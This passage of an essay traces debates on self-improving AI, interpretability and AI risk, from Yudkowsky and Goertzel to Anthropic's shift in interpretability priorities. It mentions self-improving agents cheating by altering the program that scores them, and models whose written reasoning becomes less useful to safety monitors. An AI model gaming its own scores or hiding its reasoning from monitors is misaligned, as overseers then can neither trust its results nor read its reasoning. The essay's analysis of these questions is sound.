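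Better provers could still verify narrower properties that can be stated exactly, such as that an agent's edits never alter the program that scores it, or that its code cannot access files outside a certain folder. If AI can now prove such things easily, designers could prevent some of the ways in which self-improving agents cheat, but they would still have to rely on the score for everything else.

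Claude's success also bears on the capability claim. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a trained network. It became good at proofs although no one had given it a rigorous theory of its own reasoning or proved much about the network.

### Can the builders see what they have made?

The understanding claim has held up best so far. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain neural networks completely, by splitting them into meaningful components and working out how these interact. A complete account had proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems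 where they could measure progress.

The change at Anthropic is partly due to urgency. Many safety checks rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. People may therefore learn less from written reasoning as models improve.

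The team has had more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Good expected only this kind of partial understanding in 1965. It can reveal that something is wrong without explaining everything the network does.

How much people can understand also depends on what the AI modifies. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote Python, and anyone who knows the language can read their edits. When a model edits its own weights, as in Self-Rewriting, the change is a long list of numbers. Yudkowsky's codic cortex was meant to let an AI see what code does at a glance. People now need something similar for weights, and an AI will need it too if it is to judge changes to its own weights by more than a test score.

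These results show that people can build extremely capable AI while knowing only a small part of how it works, as those who made the understanding claim had feared. They don't prove that a rigorous theory of self-modification is the only remedy. Better tools might be enough, and a theory of ideal agents might explain little about a particular network.

### The early participants in 2026

In January 2026, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky, all regulars of the old Extropians list, met online to debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate and openly sides with Yudkowsky's opponents.

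Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He argues that language models are black boxes and that a superintelligence built by the same methods would kill everyone. In 2004 he had listed combining designs that work, without understanding why they work, as one of the easy ways to wipe out humanity, so his view of the danger has changed less than his proposed response. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refuse to comply.

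More argued that doing without AGI was dangerous, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI could help to prevent it. Yudkowsky's opponents preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to a demand for perfect safety, and some thought that language models would help people build a more transparent kind of AI. The account mostly gives their arguments as a group, so Sandberg's own position is hard to separate from the others'. He and Yudkowsky agreed that one of them may have invented the paperclip maximiser, the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Vita-More said that the four were good people who had known each other for decades, but that they were not aligned.

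Goertzel still expects advanced AGI to be beneficial if people develop it well. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he argues that the mere possibility of a superintelligence with terrible goals is little evidence of what people are likely to build. He made a similar argument in 2010 about minds picked at random, and he and Yudkowsky still disagree even though the systems they had in mind then have been superseded.

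Schmidhuber has moved furthest from proof in practice. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which he helped design, keeps his original Gödel machine as its ideal but uses test results instead of proofs to guess which changes that machine would have made.
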